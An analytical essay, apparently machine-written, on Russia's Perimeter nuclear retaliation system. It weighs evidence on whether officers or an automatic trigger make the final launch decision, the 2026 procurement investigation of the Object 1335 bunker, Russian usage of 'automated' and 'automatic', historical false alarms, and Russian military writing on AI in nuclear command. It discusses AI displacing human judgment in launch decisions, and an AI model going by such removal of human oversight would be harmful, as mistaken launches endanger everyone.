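Automatic mode would not change the outcome of the false alarm or the communications failure, because the officers never acquire authority in either case. It would change the outcome only when all the conditions are met. It would guarantee retaliation after a real decapitating strike, but after a false sensor report in a crisis, it would remove the last person who could notice that the bunker's instruments show a nuclear war while the other command posts are reporting nothing unusual.

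### Whether a person was always needed

The sources divide as follows on the last step before the command missiles fly.

| Source | Date | Who or what makes the final decision |
|---|---|---|
| Belyakov's memorandum | 1980s | People, since a proposal for automatic mode was being neglected |
| Korobushin | December 1992 | Sensors, once someone has activated the system |
| Surikov | September 1993 | By implication people, since Akhromeev rejected the automatic trigger |
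| Blair | October 1993 | The system itself, once the Kremlin has activated it |
| Yarynich | After Blair's article | Officers in a protected post |

Yarynich's clarification largely refutes Blair's claim, which was based on what officers had told him, Yarynich the most important among them. The only other significant evidence for the automatic version is the 1984 test, which is compatible with both accounts. The mistake is understandable because the last step of the sequence is automatic.

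Korobushin's statement is harder to explain away. He described sensors triggering the command missiles, so he cannot have meant only the silo missiles at the end of the sequence. Kataev similarly said in a separate interview that the leadership releases a block and the sensors then control the launch. Both men had held senior posts, and Kataev had worked in the department that Belyakov headed.

Kataev and Korobushin may have been describing the design that Surikov said he had submitted. Kataev's department would have seen the proposal, and Korobushin, on Surikov's account, had advised Akhromeev about it. A few years later, they might have described it to an American without carefully distinguishing what the engineers had designed from what the forces had put into service. Alternatively, the equipment may have existed and the General Staff may have chosen not to use it. Korobushin's remark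 that the system "is not on" fits this possibility, and Podvig believes the automatic capability already existed in the 1980s. Surikov's claim that nobody ever built the trigger contradicts this, and as its designer he should have known. Podvig's argument rests largely on the logic of the system. Once sensors can detect explosions and a circuit can detect lost contact, connecting both to the launch equipment is a modest further step.

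Most probably, engineers in the 1980s designed an automatic trigger, some party officials wanted it, and the military kept officers in charge of the final decision. The memorandum, Surikov and Yarynich all support this account from different positions. Khodorkovsky reports that Podvig has found no documentary evidence that the Soviet Perimeter ever operated in fully automatic mode. It remains unclear whether the trigger was built but never used.

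Yarynich's account establishes that a person made the final decision on whether to launch, but not that his orders allowed him to refuse. None of the witnesses disclosed what orders the officers in the protected post worked under. An officer with written instructions to launch whenever the conditions were met would have had to disobey them to prevent a mistaken war, while one with orders to use his judgment could have waited for more information.

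### From the 1980s to the present

Hines spoke to Korobushin and Surikov after the collapse of the Soviet Union, whose secrets they had sworn to keep, and before the new Russian state had decided how to treat people who talked. Earlier in the project, in 1989 and 1990, several interviewees doubted that the Cold War was over, and discomfort with tape recorders was more common. Hines and colleagues say the level of detail varies across their record. Nobody has since collected comparable testimony about the Russian system, and Yarynich died in 2012.

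The older testimony is most useful on matters that change slowly. Russia still must get an order from a surviving command post to surviving missiles, and a command missile remains a sensible way to do it. The witnesses' memories of the sequence are therefore a reasonable guide to how it works today, even though newer missiles have replaced the ones they knew.

The choice between a human and an automatic final step can change much faster. If the equipment allows both, the leadership can switch between them with an order that satellites would not detect and retired officers would not hear about. Belyakov's proposal provided for such a switch as war approached, so even someone who knew how Perimeter operated on an ordinary day in 1985 could not have been sure how it would operate in a crisis. Viktor Khalin, a retired general who worked on the system again in the mid-2000s, has since written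 that it can retaliate in either mode, but he did not disclose which one Russia uses.

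## Evidence that Perimeter is in service and has been modernized

Khalin is one of several Russian officers and officials who have described Perimeter, or a bunker linked to it, as part of today's forces. Until September 2026, brief remarks like theirs made up most of the public evidence that the system still existed after the Soviet Union collapsed. That month three news organizations published findings from purchase records for Object 1335, the command post inside Kosvinsky Kamen. Specialists then disagreed over whether Russia had revived the system or only upgraded it.

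### What officials have said

The clearest official statement dates from December 2011. Sergei Karakaev, commander of the Strategic Missile Forces, told the newspaper Komsomolskaya Pravda that Perimeter existed and was on combat duty, meaning that crews kept it ready for immediate use. He said its missiles could deliver the launch command if the signal could not reach some launchers another way. He described a backup means of communication but did not say who or what would order the command missiles to launch.

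In November 2018 Viktor Yesin told the weekly Zvezda that Perimeter "is functioning, and it is even improved". *“Dead Hand” Alive and Modernized?*, a post on the blog Russian Defense Policy, translates a news agency's report of the interview. Yesin had headed the main staff of the missile forces from 1994 to 1996, so he must have known the system well then, but he did not disclose how he knew about later improvements. Asked whether Perimeter could guarantee retaliation, he replied that Russia would have few means left by the time it operated, because only missiles that had survived the first strike could launch. The post notes that Yesin did not mention sensors or explain how anyone would switch the system on.

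Putin is the most senior source, but his remarks of November 2020 are the least specific. According to The Moscow Times, he told military and defence industry officials that an "absolutely secure facility" for controlling the strategic nuclear forces, among others, was nearly complete. He wanted control systems to keep working even after a nuclear strike, and urged the officials to continue upgrading them however modern they already were. His quoted words do not mention Perimeter or the facility's location, and the newspaper added the reference to Perimeter.

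Two officers have since published more specific information about the bunker, which the journalists used to identify its purpose. The Insider summarizes these publications in *Times report says Russia reactivated its “Dead Hand” nuclear retaliation system* (2026).

| Speaker | Standing | Date | What he named | Claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karakaev | Serving commander of the missile forces | 2011 | Perimeter | On combat duty |
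| Yesin | Retired, former chief of their main staff | 2018 | Perimeter | Functioning and improved |
| Putin | President | 2020 | Neither | A protected command post is nearly complete |
| Khalin | Retired, led the modernization of 2005–2010 | 2022 | Perimeter and Object 1335 | Work is under way to put Perimeter's automation system on experimental combat duty |
| Colonel Y. Andreyev | Colonel | 2025 | Object 1335 | On combat duty since 2023, after years of trial operation |

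Perimeter may not have been in service continuously. Mikhail Timoshenko, a retired Russian colonel, wrote in Komsomolskaya Pravda that Russia took it off combat duty in June 1995, at American insistence, as part of the START I arms reduction treaty. The Russian Defense Policy blog reports this with a question mark after the treaty's name. Timoshenko may have been thinking of the older command missiles in silos, since Russia presumably already had a mobile successor. If he was right about the whole system, it had returned to duty by the time Karakaev spoke.

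### Two million purchase documents

On 26 September 2026, The Sunday Times, the Danish investigative outlet Danwatch and the Dossier Center, a Russian investigative group in exile, published joint findings on Object 1335. Mikhail Khodorkovsky founded the Dossier Center, so his article on Perimeter is not independent of its work.

Danwatch's *Military documents reveal how Russia has reactivated a top-secret doomsday system* (2026) draws on more than two million documents on Russian military procurement, which the journalists collected from a public database over many months in 2024. The authorities repeatedly tried to restrict access to the database, but the journalists got around this with scripts and a network of servers in Russia, Kazakhstan and Belarus. The documents include hundreds of original blueprints of missile bases. The journalists also studied satellite images and photographs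 posted by Russian soldiers, and interviewed former soldiers from the base and a Russian major general.

The Defence Ministry placed thousands of orders for Object 1335 from 2018 onwards. The New Voice of Ukraine's *Russia upgrades secret Ural bunker tied to ‘Dead Hand’ nuclear command system* (2026) lists the totals up to August 2024, and The Insider gives some figures for 2020.

| Item | 2018 to August 2024 | 2020 alone |
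|---|---|---|
| Steel | At least 22,000 tonnes | |
| Cement | At least 56,500 tonnes | |
| Sand and crushed stone | 13,000 tonnes | |
| Steel pipe | 170 km | |
| Electrical cable | About 600 km | 361 km |
| Lamps | 14,000 | 5,429 |
| Transformers | 30 | 30 |
| Ventilation units | 182 | 160 |

The steel weighs about three times as much as the metal frame of the Eiffel Tower. Professor Per Goltermann of the Technical University of Denmark estimated that the cement would make about 150,000 cubic metres of concrete, at a normal mix of 377 kilograms of cement per cubic metre. That much concrete would line nearly seven kilometres of six-metre-wide tunnel to a thickness of one metre.

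Danwatch describes its totals as minimums, and the recorded amount of sand and stone suggests that it is right. Concrete is mostly sand and stone, and 150,000 cubic metres of it would need roughly 270,000 tonnes of them, about twenty times the recorded amount. Either the builders crushed rock from the mountain or many orders are missing from the collection.

The records may end in August 2024 only because the journalists collected them that year, so the work did not necessarily stop then. The Insider reports that the procurement files go back to 2011, so the jump in 2018 probably reflects a real increase, unless earlier orders were secret.

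Construction records examined by the Dossier Center mention at least 24 underground spaces connected to a compressed-air system. The main entrance and the emergency exits are about 2.5 kilometres apart in a straight line. A former soldier from the unit guarding the mountain said that people could travel through the tunnels by bus. In satellite images, the journalists found large heaps of excavated rock, a new road and what appear to be six new entrances.

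Putin was probably talking about Object 1335 in November 2020. That year, contractors used all the recorded transformers, almost nine-tenths of the ventilation units and about 60 percent of the cable. Builders mostly install such equipment after the digging is done, which fits a project in its final stage. Putin's phrase "absolutely secure" also resembles the official term for the site, a command post of "absolute" protection. But he may have meant a different post for the top leadership, and orders for Object 1335 continued for almost four more years.

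### A project older than the purchases

The Dossier Center also found a photograph of a poster on the history of military unit 20003, which operates Object 1335. Podvig published a translation. The poster, the officers' accounts and the purchase records together give the following history.

| Date | Event | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1975–1980 | Engineers propose a post of "absolute" protection with reserve radio links, and a design bureau starts looking for a site | Poster |
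| 1981 | Specialists measure how well the mountain's rock conducts electricity | Poster |
| 1982 | Construction begins | Poster |
| May 2005 | Putin signs a secret decree on a new part of the control system | Khalin |
| By 2010 | Engineers have tested the new system and sent it to the site | Khalin |
| 2018 | Large orders for building materials begin | Purchase records |
| 2023 | The facility goes on combat duty | Andreyev |

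The entry on the rock explains the choice of mountain. A command post that can receive and send radio signals through the rock does not depend entirely on antennas on the surface, which an attack would probably destroy. A radio wave fades as it passes through material that conducts electricity, and it fades faster at higher frequencies. The distance over which it falls to about 37 percent of its strength is roughly

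503 × √(resistivity ÷ frequency) metres,

with resistivity in ohm-metres and frequency in hertz. At 30 kilohertz, a long-wave frequency, this distance is about 29 metres in wet soil with a resistivity of 100 ohm-metres. In dry, solid rock with a resistivity of 10,000 it is about 290 metres. These values are only illustrative, but the poster states that the measurements confirmed the mountain's unusual "radio transparency".

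According to InternetUA (2026), a Ukrainian site that summarized the Sunday Times article, the Object 1335 bunker could use long-wave radio to reach mobile launchers carrying command missiles, which would then relay the order.

DSnews (2026), a Ukrainian site that summarizes the Dossier Center's story, reports that Khalin helped create Perimeter in the 1970s before leading its modernization. By his account, the new control equipment was ready eight years before the large orders for steel and cement began. The work after 2018 therefore looks like the construction stage of a programme that Putin had approved in 2005. It is unclear why construction started so late.

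### The command missiles

Replacing the command missiles would be stronger evidence that Russia is modernizing Perimeter itself than construction of the bunker, because the bunker is only one of many posts that can use the missiles. According to Khodorkovsky, the planned replacement, Sirena-M, was due by 2025. Russian weapons programmes often run late, so the date alone does not establish that Sirena-M is in service.

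The plan suggests that the existing Sirena is still in use, since Sirena-M is named after it and the armed forces would normally order new versions of systems they still use. Replacing the missile that carries the transmitter would extend the system's life without changing who decides to launch it.

The missiles and the purchase records for one mountain provide evidence about only part of the command system, and none about the condition of its aircraft. The agency report on Yesin's interview describes Perimeter as one component of a Soviet system called Zveno ("Link"), which also included command aircraft. These would have trailed an eight-kilometre antenna to send launch orders to missiles across the country, while separate relay aircraft passed the orders to distant regions and to submarines.

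### What purchase records can establish

The records are strong evidence of a large, expensive construction project because contractors and clerks wrote them to buy things, with no foreign reader in mind, and the satellite images independently confirm the digging. The records also date the work much more precisely than the officers' remarks do.

The orders are good evidence that the builders expected an attack. They include filters against chemical and biological agents and radioactive dust, and electrical equipment that can withstand earthquakes, which would also help it survive the ground shock of a nuclear explosion. The explosion-proof heaters are weaker evidence than their name suggests, because in electrical engineering the term usually means that a device will not ignite gas around it. Mines routinely use such equipment.

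The poster and the officers' publications link Object 1335 to nuclear command by identifying it as a missile forces command post, and Khalin's writing ties it to Perimeter. One procurement document describes a site for control, communications and security systems, and contractors needed a licence from the Federal Security Service for work involving state secrets, but these details would fit many kinds of military headquarters.

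The same procurement document mentions permanent facilities for personnel on combat duty and in routine operations. This is a small piece of evidence about automation because it means Russia expects people to work in the bunker, but it does not establish that they make the final decision. An automatic system would also need technicians, and officers might be there to run the post when it operates in automated mode.

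The published quantities cannot show which mode the system operates in. If Object 1335 once needed an officer to turn a key, connecting the warning signal directly to the launch circuit might take only a few metres of the 600 kilometres of cable, and reversing that change might take only a switch. DSnews reports that the documents contain no evidence that the system has ever worked in automatic mode, but orders for materials such as cement would be unlikely to contain such evidence.

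The records also provide little information about software. In 2019 the ministry bought refrigeration equipment with a combined capacity of about 5 megawatts. According to the Dossier Center, a bunker would need this to remove heat from communications equipment, transmitters and computers running continuously. That capacity could cool a few thousand of the chips that companies use for large AI models, but it could also cool powerful radio transmitters, which turn much of their electricity into heat. Some of it may be a reserve. Even a complete list of the computers would not show what their programs do or whether an officer can overrule them.

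A contractor would be even less likely to see anything about launch authority. The officers' standing orders, and the conditions under which they may act without orders from Moscow, are presumably kept on paper in a safe. BFM.ru, a Russian business news site, notes that The Times conceded it could not confirm the exact purpose of some parts of the complex (BFM.ru, 2026).

### Revived or never switched off

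Danwatch calls the work a reactivation and writes that military analysts had believed for decades that Object 1335 was dormant. Jeffrey Lewis, a nuclear weapons specialist at Stanford University, told the outlet that the simplest explanation was that "the Russians are probably putting the Dead Hand back into operation".

Podvig rejects this reading. "Nothing was ever deactivated," he told The Insider. He accepts that Russia recently completed a significant upgrade of the bunker, which probably expanded the site's capabilities. But he sees no sign that the site's function or the basic principles of Russian command have changed, and he regards such upgrades as a normal part of running a nuclear force. He thinks the poster leaves no doubt that the facility had been operating for some time. Podvig discloses that he is quoted in the Dossier Center's story, and he credits the story with not claiming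 that the site was reactivated.

Podvig has the better case on whether the system had lapsed. Seven years before the large orders began, Karakaev said that Perimeter was on combat duty, and in the year they started, Yesin called it functioning. Neither statement rules out a gap between 1995 and 2011, but the only evidence for such a gap is Timoshenko's article, and the journalists date the supposed revival much later.

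If Object 1335 went on combat duty only in 2023, after years of trial operation, Andreyev's claim that it had been in operation all along is harder to explain. Khalin's wording suggests an explanation. He wrote in 2022 about placing the *automation system* on experimental duty, so Andreyev may have meant that the new equipment had passed its trials while the older post or other reserve posts covered the task. Both sides would then be partly right, because Russia put something new into service at the mountain without having to revive Perimeter itself.

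Podvig's claim that the function is unchanged is weaker than his claim about continuity, because it relies on the absence of any sign of change, and a change in operating mode would leave few signs. Khalin wrote in 2026 that the facility has the technical capability for an automatic retaliatory strike. Podvig replies that this capability existed in the 1980s. His reply is hard to reconcile with a 2006 post, quoted by The Insider, in which he maintained that the Soviet Union never built an automatic system and that Perimeter "did not and does not have an 'automatic response'". The difference is partly one of terms, since the 2006 remark concerns only the missiles and the later one concerns the whole command arrangement. But he also seems more willing now to believe that the equipment allows automatic operation.

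Other experts have discussed Russia's motives more than its equipment. Andy Weber, who oversaw nuclear, chemical and biological defence programmes at the Pentagon under President Obama, told The Sunday Times that he was not surprised by the expansion and that Putin is extremely paranoid about decapitating strikes. Tom Røseth of the Norwegian Defence University College thinks Russia is protecting the site against every kind of attack, and links the work to America's use of bunker-busting bombs in Iran. Lewis, in the Dossier Center's story, mentions Russian fears that the United States could do to Putin what it did to Iran's leader. He adds that the Kremlin regards the site as stabilizing because it gives leaders more confidence and time.

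The dates make Iran an unlikely explanation for the project. The United States dropped its largest bunker-busting bombs there in June 2025, after the last recorded orders and twenty years after Putin's decree. Those attacks may well have convinced Russian officials that the money was well spent. Lewis's more general explanation, that Russia worries about increasingly accurate American conventional weapons, fits the chronology better. That worry predates the attacks on Iran, since Putin was already complaining publicly about such weapons in 2015.

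### Official silence

The Kremlin did not answer the journalists' questions, and neither it nor the Defence Ministry appears to have issued a public confirmation or denial by early December 2026. This silence does not amount to confirmation, because a government would have the same reason not to discuss a secret command post whether it had changed nothing or automated everything.

Russian commentators outside the government have said more. According to Vesti (2026), Alexander Kazakov, a member of the Moscow think tank the Council on Foreign and Defence Policy, said that Perimeter had always worked around the clock and that its modernization was a separate piece of news. Lenta.ru (2026), relaying an article from the nationalist outlet Tsargrad, also found no evidence that anyone had switched it off since the 1980s. Both agree with Podvig, but neither offers any evidence of access to the system.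 BFM.ru cites a more sceptical Russian academician, who considers foreign reports about the secret system mostly conjecture. It calls him Alexander Arbatov but presumably means Alexei Arbatov, a prominent arms control specialist. His assessment is fair to the claims about the system's operating mode, but less so to the evidence of physical construction.

The government newspaper Rossiyskaya Gazeta (2026) reported the investigation the day after it appeared and did not dispute it. The article also states as fact that a complex AI-based program decides whether to fire the command missiles, and says that leaders can start Perimeter on a timer, so that it acts unless someone stops it before the timer runs out.

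Neither claim has a named source. The first repeats a claim that Ryabikhin called unconfirmed in 2019. The second resembles a design that, according to Podvig's book on Russian nuclear forces, planners rejected because they might be unable to stop the process once it had begun. The newspaper also quotes a developer of the system named "Vladimir Yarynin". This is apparently a garbled version of Valery Yarynich, who spent years explaining that officers made the decision. The article looks like a compilation of older press stories, and publication in a government newspaper does not make it an official disclosure.

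## "Automated" and "automatic" in Russian usage

Two Russian adjectives are easy to confuse in translation. *Avtomatizirovannyi* ("automated") describes work that people do with machines, while *avtomaticheskii* ("automatic") describes work that a machine does alone. Engineers usually distinguish them, but journalists in Russia and abroad often don't. The difference matters here because Viktor Khalin, the retired major general who led the modernization of Perimeter's control equipment, has used both words in one sentence about how Russia could retaliate.

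### What the technical standard requires

The formal definition of an automated system comes from *ГОСТ 34.003-90*, a Soviet state standard that took effect on 1 January 1992, days after the Soviet Union dissolved. It defines the system as personnel together with the equipment and software that automate their work, so the people are part of the system, not just its users. A 1989 Soviet guideline, *Автоматизированные системы. Основные положения*, similarly calls such systems "organizational-technical".

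The standard covers systems that process information in management, research, design and other fields. It excludes systems that make, assemble or transport physical things. Its scope therefore includes a network that carries launch orders but not the machinery that opens a silo door.

The definition requires people to be in the system but does not specify what they must do there. A network would count as automated whether an officer decided if a nuclear war should start or only acknowledged messages. The term is therefore weaker in engineering than in debates about Perimeter, where "automated mode" implies that a person takes the final step. An automated system can also have automatic parts. For example, warnings of a missile attack move from one threat level to the next without an operator, although officers staff the system as a whole.

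Russian names for command systems generally use "automated" rather than "automatic". The standard term for a network that delivers orders to the forces is *avtomatizirovannaya sistema boyevogo upravleniya*, "automated combat control system". In two Russian texts translated in *“Dead Hand” Alive and Modernized?*, the retired colonel Mikhail Timoshenko calls Kazbek, the leadership's nuclear command network, an automated system, and in 2018 the news agency Interfax used the same word for Perimeter. These names are reasonable evidence that people work in both systems, but not that a person decides whether to launch.

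The word "automatic" does appear in the name of the Moscow institute that developed Kazbek, the Scientific Research Institute of Automatic Equipment. This is consistent with the distinction, because an automated system can contain automatic devices. The blog's translator rendered the name as "Automated Equipment", the reverse of the usual mistake of translating "automated" as "automatic".

A 2022 Defence Ministry notice illustrates what "automated" normally means in practice, which is that machines speed up the work while officials still make the decisions. The notice, reprinted in *Veteran Missileman* (2022), a quarterly newspaper for former members of the missile forces, reports that the forces have installed digital communications in command posts down to the level of a missile division. According to the ministry, the new equipment shortens the command cycle and improves the quality of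 officials' decisions.

### How "automated" becomes "automatic"

Even a correct translation can mislead, because English also uses "automated" for processes that involve no people, such as automated email replies. In his September 2026 post, Podvig quotes the Russian terms accurately but also writes that the system could in principle run in "an automated mode" with no further human input. In the next paragraph he calls the same arrangement "automatic mode".

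Blair's 1993 article is the most influential Western report to present Perimeter as more automatic than its Russian source did. Yarynich's later correction made clear that Blair had mistaken a description of the last step for a description of the whole process, so the error went beyond confusing "automated" with "automatic."

Something similar happened in September 2026, when the Greek defence magazine Ptisi ran a headline about a "Dead Hand" for launching intercontinental missiles without human intervention, the day after the investigation of Object 1335 appeared. The Russian source for automatic operation was Khalin, who had described it as one of two modes. The headline left out the other mode and presented automatic operation as the way the system works rather than as something it can do.

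Danwatch, one of the three outlets behind the investigation, did not make that claim. It wrote that after a nuclear attack an order "would be sent from inside this mountain", which leaves unclear whether an officer or an automatic system would send it.

Russian journalists make the same mistake, so translation cannot be the only cause. In its report on the investigation, the government newspaper Rossiyskaya Gazeta called Perimeter a system of "automatic" retaliation. Timoshenko called Kazbek automated but wrote that Perimeter assessed the situation and made decisions independently. A Western reporter who translated either text accurately could still misdescribe the system.

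A stronger claim is that Perimeter uses artificial intelligence, which Ryabikhin called unconfirmed but Rossiyskaya Gazeta printed as fact. On 1 October 2026 Life.ru, a Russian tabloid site that receives money from the Ministry of Digital Development, claimed in a headline that the Dead Hand's "neural network", a kind of learning program, would send NATO to the Stone Age. The site nevertheless described Perimeter in the article's introduction as a legendary Soviet system, and it illustrated the article with an image from ChatGPT.

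Khalin's quoted words do not mention artificial intelligence, and neither do the public remarks by Karakaev and Yesin, the two missile forces generals who confirmed that Perimeter was in service.

### Khalin's two modes

Khalin's statement is harder to dismiss, because the word "automatic" is in the original Russian. He wrote that the system can work "как в автоматизированном, так и в автоматическом режиме" ("both in automated and in automatic mode"). The sentence would be pointless if he thought the two words meant the same thing.

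According to Khodorkovsky, the statement appeared in *Veteran Missileman*. The newspaper is close to the missile forces, though it is not a technical journal. The 2022 issue with the ministry's notice opens with a Victory Day greeting from Karakaev, the forces' serving commander. Khalin was writing mainly for former colleagues, some of whom would know the terminology well. He may also have wanted to show them that the project he had led was a success, which would give him a reason to emphasize everything the equipment could do.

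Khodorkovsky reports that Khalin said the military and political leadership now has "virtually reliable" technical means of retaliating in either mode. He explains that in automated mode a person makes the final decision and can hesitate, question the information and recheck it. In automatic mode, the leadership activates the system, which can then retaliate without another human decision once the programmed conditions are met.

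That explanation is careful, but the line beneath his headline, which says the system "can now retaliate without human involvement", omits the leaders who would have to switch it on. The word "now" also suggests that the capability is new. The Dossier Center's own story did not claim a reactivation and seems to have been more restrained.

Khalin was probably describing the decision at the command post, since Podvig and Khodorkovsky both understand him that way, although they disagree about its importance. But he might have meant something narrower. Timoshenko uses "automatic mode" for launchers that have already received an order from a command missile and carry it out without their crews. If Khalin used the phrase the same way, his two modes would be two ways of executing an order, with or without crews turning keys, and he would have disclosed nothing about who gives the order. The Insider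 quotes him on an "automatic retaliatory strike", which fits either meaning.

Even on that reading, Khalin described only what the equipment can do, not how Russia operates it.

### Podvig's reply

Podvig's view that the capability existed in the 1980s is compatible with Khalin's account if engineers kept an existing option when they replaced the equipment after 2005. Khalin's "now" might then refer to the new equipment's reliability.

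Podvig also argues that the two modes differ little at a reserve command post. The officers there watch for a set of conditions, and a light on the instrument panel comes on when those conditions hold. In one mode an operator sees the light and turns the key, while in the other the signal that turns on the light also goes to the key's circuit.

Whether replacing the operator with a wire raises the risk of a mistaken launch depends on how often he would refuse to launch. Suppose a fault has falsely satisfied all the conditions. If the operator has orders to launch whenever the light comes on, and always follows orders, replacing him does not change the risk. If he would recognize the fault and refuse half the time, replacing him doubles the chance of a mistaken launch. Podvig's argument is right if the operator would always launch, but Podvig does not know whether Russia's officers would,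 because their standing orders are secret.

Podvig sees the greater danger earlier in the process, in the assessment of warning data and the preliminary command, because the people involved may simply approve whatever the computers show them. The Russian International Affairs Council, a Moscow think tank, raises a similar concern in a commentary. It says elements of artificial intelligence already support decisions about strategic nuclear forces, and warns that they could entirely replace officers' own analysis of a military situation.

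### Petrov's advantage

The standard example of a person correcting a machine is Stanislav Petrov, who reported that the alarm of September 1983 was false. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) describes the political tension at the time. The United States was preparing to deploy Pershing II ballistic missiles and ground-launched cruise missiles in Europe, so an officer had reason to believe an attack was real.

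Petrov knew much more about the software than an ordinary duty officer would have. According to Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018), he was deputy head of the department of combat algorithms and spent most of his time fine-tuning the warning system's programs. He also worked regular 12-hour shifts at the control centre to keep up with the system. It had entered service in late 1982 before it was fully ready, and Petrov was well placed to know that. His example is better evidence of what someone who maintains a program can add than of what an officer who has only learned to operate it can.

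He also seems to have reasoned that nobody starts a nuclear war with five missiles. This was good judgment about American intentions, which the program did not try to assess. But the same reasoning would have failed if the system had falsely reported five hundred missiles. A large false attack looks more plausible than a small one, and people may also check it less.

According to Podvig's account of Soviet procedure, the alarm could at worst have led immediately to a preliminary command. Petrov therefore made his judgment at the stage Podvig considers most important. His judgment made the false alarm less likely to go further, but other people and safeguards still stood between it and a launch.

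### An order that most officers recognized as false

In the mid-1970s, only one of about thirty command centres obeyed a mistaken alert order. This is better evidence for human judgment than Petrov's case alone. The officers who suspected a mistake did not need his special knowledge. If officers at a reserve post also rejected about 29 in 30 false signals, replacing the officers with a circuit would make a mistaken launch from that post about thirty times more likely.

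That rate almost certainly does not apply to officers at a reserve post. The officers in the 1970s received the order in peacetime, presumably with nothing else to suggest a war, and they could contact headquarters. Ignoring a genuine order for a few minutes would have delayed an increase in readiness. Officers at a reserve post would have to judge the signals during a crisis, after losing contact with Moscow and receiving a report of nuclear explosions. If they hesitated, Russia might not retaliate at all.

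The episode can also serve as an argument for automation. Under the written procedure, only the division that obeyed had done its job. A commander who valued human judgment would be relieved by that result, but one who feared that his forces might not carry out a real order would see nearly thirty failures. Surikov's design for an automatic trigger, which the General Staff rejected, would have removed the uncertainty about whether forces would obey.

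### When people follow the checklist

Podvig's strongest evidence against relying on human judgment comes from the United States. In *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023), he uses declassified documents to reconstruct two false alarms caused by a faulty 47-cent computer chip, which inserted the digit 2 into messages about the number of incoming missiles.

At 02:25 on 3 June, a display at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the American bombers, showed two missiles launched from submarines. Eighteen seconds later it showed 200. The duty controller ordered crews to their aircraft within about two minutes and had them start their engines. The North American air defence command, which received data from all the sensors, reported that none had detected an attack. The display cleared and the crews shut down the engines, but soon the display showed 2,020 land-based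 missiles.

The Pentagon's display then showed missiles as well, and the duty officer there called a conference at 02:39. According to a Senate report, every command post was convinced that the data were false. Nevertheless, the duty officer raised the conference to a higher level at 02:49, which normally involves steps to protect the command system. A command aircraft took off in the Pacific two minutes later. The alert lasted 33 minutes.

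Three days later the fault returned. Strategic Air Command sent its crews to their aircraft again, although everyone knew the system was producing errors. The command stayed on alert for 13 minutes after the conference concluded that there was no attack.

Podvig concludes that "having a human in the loop does not really guarantee anything". The officers had direct data from some of the sensors, yet gave great weight to a display of random numbers because their checklists required a response to it. He suspects that a display produced by sophisticated artificial intelligence would be even harder to overrule, because the higher command centre might not know how the program had reached its result.

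His conclusion is somewhat too pessimistic. The officers established that there was no attack, and they took only steps they could reverse. An automatic system connected to the display would have had nothing to make it stop. Still, the officers kept acting on the data well after they knew it was wrong, which is a serious weakness if there are only ten minutes to decide.

| | Soviet false order, mid-1970s | American false alarms, 1980 | Petrov, 1983 | Officers at a reserve post |
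|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the equipment reported | An order to raise readiness | Up to 2,020 missiles | Several missiles | Explosions and lost contact with Moscow |
| How people could check it | By contacting headquarters | Direct data from some sensors, calls to other posts | A satellite image and knowledge of the software | Unknown, probably very little |
| Result of accepting a false report | Missiles at higher readiness | Aircraft ready to take off | A more credible alarm for the General Staff | A nuclear launch |
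| What people did | One division obeyed, the rest did not | Took precautions while doubting the data | Reported a false alarm | No known case |

In all three historical cases, people were able to add real judgment because they had a second source of information and could wait without serious consequences. The officers in the last column have neither advantage, which supports Podvig's view that their presence may matter little. Giving them an independent link to other command posts and permission to wait would probably improve safety more than requiring a person to turn the key.

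But Podvig's two arguments do not fit together perfectly. If the preliminary command is the dangerous step, the danger depends partly on the mode of the reserve post. A president who issues the command to gain time still leaves a decision to the officers in automated mode, but in automatic mode he makes the last human decision himself, perhaps within minutes and based on a computer's assessment that he cannot check. A false alarm alone would still not be enough for a launch, but automatic mode would turn the command from a precaution into conditional authorization for nuclear war, and the president would need to know which he was approving.

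## Russian military journals on AI in the strategic forces

Russian officers and defence scientists have published many ideas for using artificial intelligence in the nuclear forces. Most concern supply, maintenance, guard duty, radar data and communications. Few authors discuss the decision to launch, and those who do generally want people to make it.

The Strategic Missile Forces' 2009 encyclopaedia, published well before the current AI boom, defines military AI as research into systems that imitate human perception and reasoning. According to Stefanovich, it lists decision support, missile guidance and expert systems as uses. An expert system applies knowledge that engineers have collected from specialists, and it can explain how it reached an answer. Newer software based on neural networks, which learn from examples, usually cannot do this, so it is harder to check.

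The best guide to this writing is the European Leadership Network's *Russian thinking on AI integration and interaction with nuclear command and control* (2023), a survey by the Russian researcher Oleg Shakirov. He found two groups of authors who only occasionally overlap. Officers and engineers write about equipment in military journals, while international relations scholars write in other publications about arms control and stability.

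### What a journal article is evidence of

A journal article may describe a real programme, one officer's idea or an institute's bid for money, and readers can seldom tell which from the text. Vasily Burenok, one of the most prominent Russian authors on military AI, headed the Defence Ministry's 46th Central Research Institute when Shakirov wrote. In 2021 the ministry made the institute its lead organization for military AI research. Burenok calls AI "one of the main venues for scientific and technological progress", in Shakirov's translation. He may well believe this, but he is also making the case for his institute's work.

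An article is better evidence of a programme if it names equipment in service or reports a test on it. By this standard, the literature offers strong evidence of programmes for guarding missile bases but weak evidence of programmes for advising commanders.

Secret work does not appear in these journals. In 2022 Defence Minister Sergei Shoigu approved a concept for developing and using weapons with AI, but the ministry has not published it. The lack of articles on automating a launch is therefore poor evidence that nobody is working on it. The journals are also not a reliable guide to what the forces will buy. Puranen and Kukkola (2025), in *A Eurasian Paradigm of Intelligent Warfare*, examined Russian military writing from January 2014 to October 2024 and note that the armed forces kept preparing for high-tech limited wars and nuclear deterrence while the theorists wrote about more futuristic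 kinds of conflict.

### Classifying warning data

The following proposals deserve the most attention if Podvig is right that the main danger lies in assessing an alarm. Stefanovich expects AI to help establish the scale of an attack, its source and the attacker's possible intentions, and then to help prepare a response. Lieutenant Colonel Andrey Zhuravlev argues that modern equipment produces more radar imagery than people can process effectively, and he recommends using neural networks to process it. His argument appears in Knowt's online study notes, which summarize Shakirov's survey.

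Bogdanov, Petrov and colleagues at the Military Academy of Aerospace Defence in Tver combined a neural network with a Kalman filter to estimate how many jet aircraft are in a group (*Synthesis of Optimal Algorithm of Recognition Numerical Model of Group Air Target*, 2022). A Kalman filter predicts an object's next position, then uses the new radar measurement to correct its estimate. The work is meant for air defence, not missile warning. But since 2024 Russia's published conditions for nuclear use have included a "massive" take-off of aircraft, so such a count could also matter to the leadership.

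The closest published work to missile warning comes from Belarus. Apochkina, Prokofyeva and Aporovich (2025), at a command-systems company in Minsk, trained neural networks to recognize types of ballistic missile from radar tracks, using the missile's height and a measure of its energy. Once the engines stop, a missile trades speed for height while its total energy stays almost constant. Dividing that energy by the missile's weight gives roughly

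height + speed² ÷ (2 × *g*),

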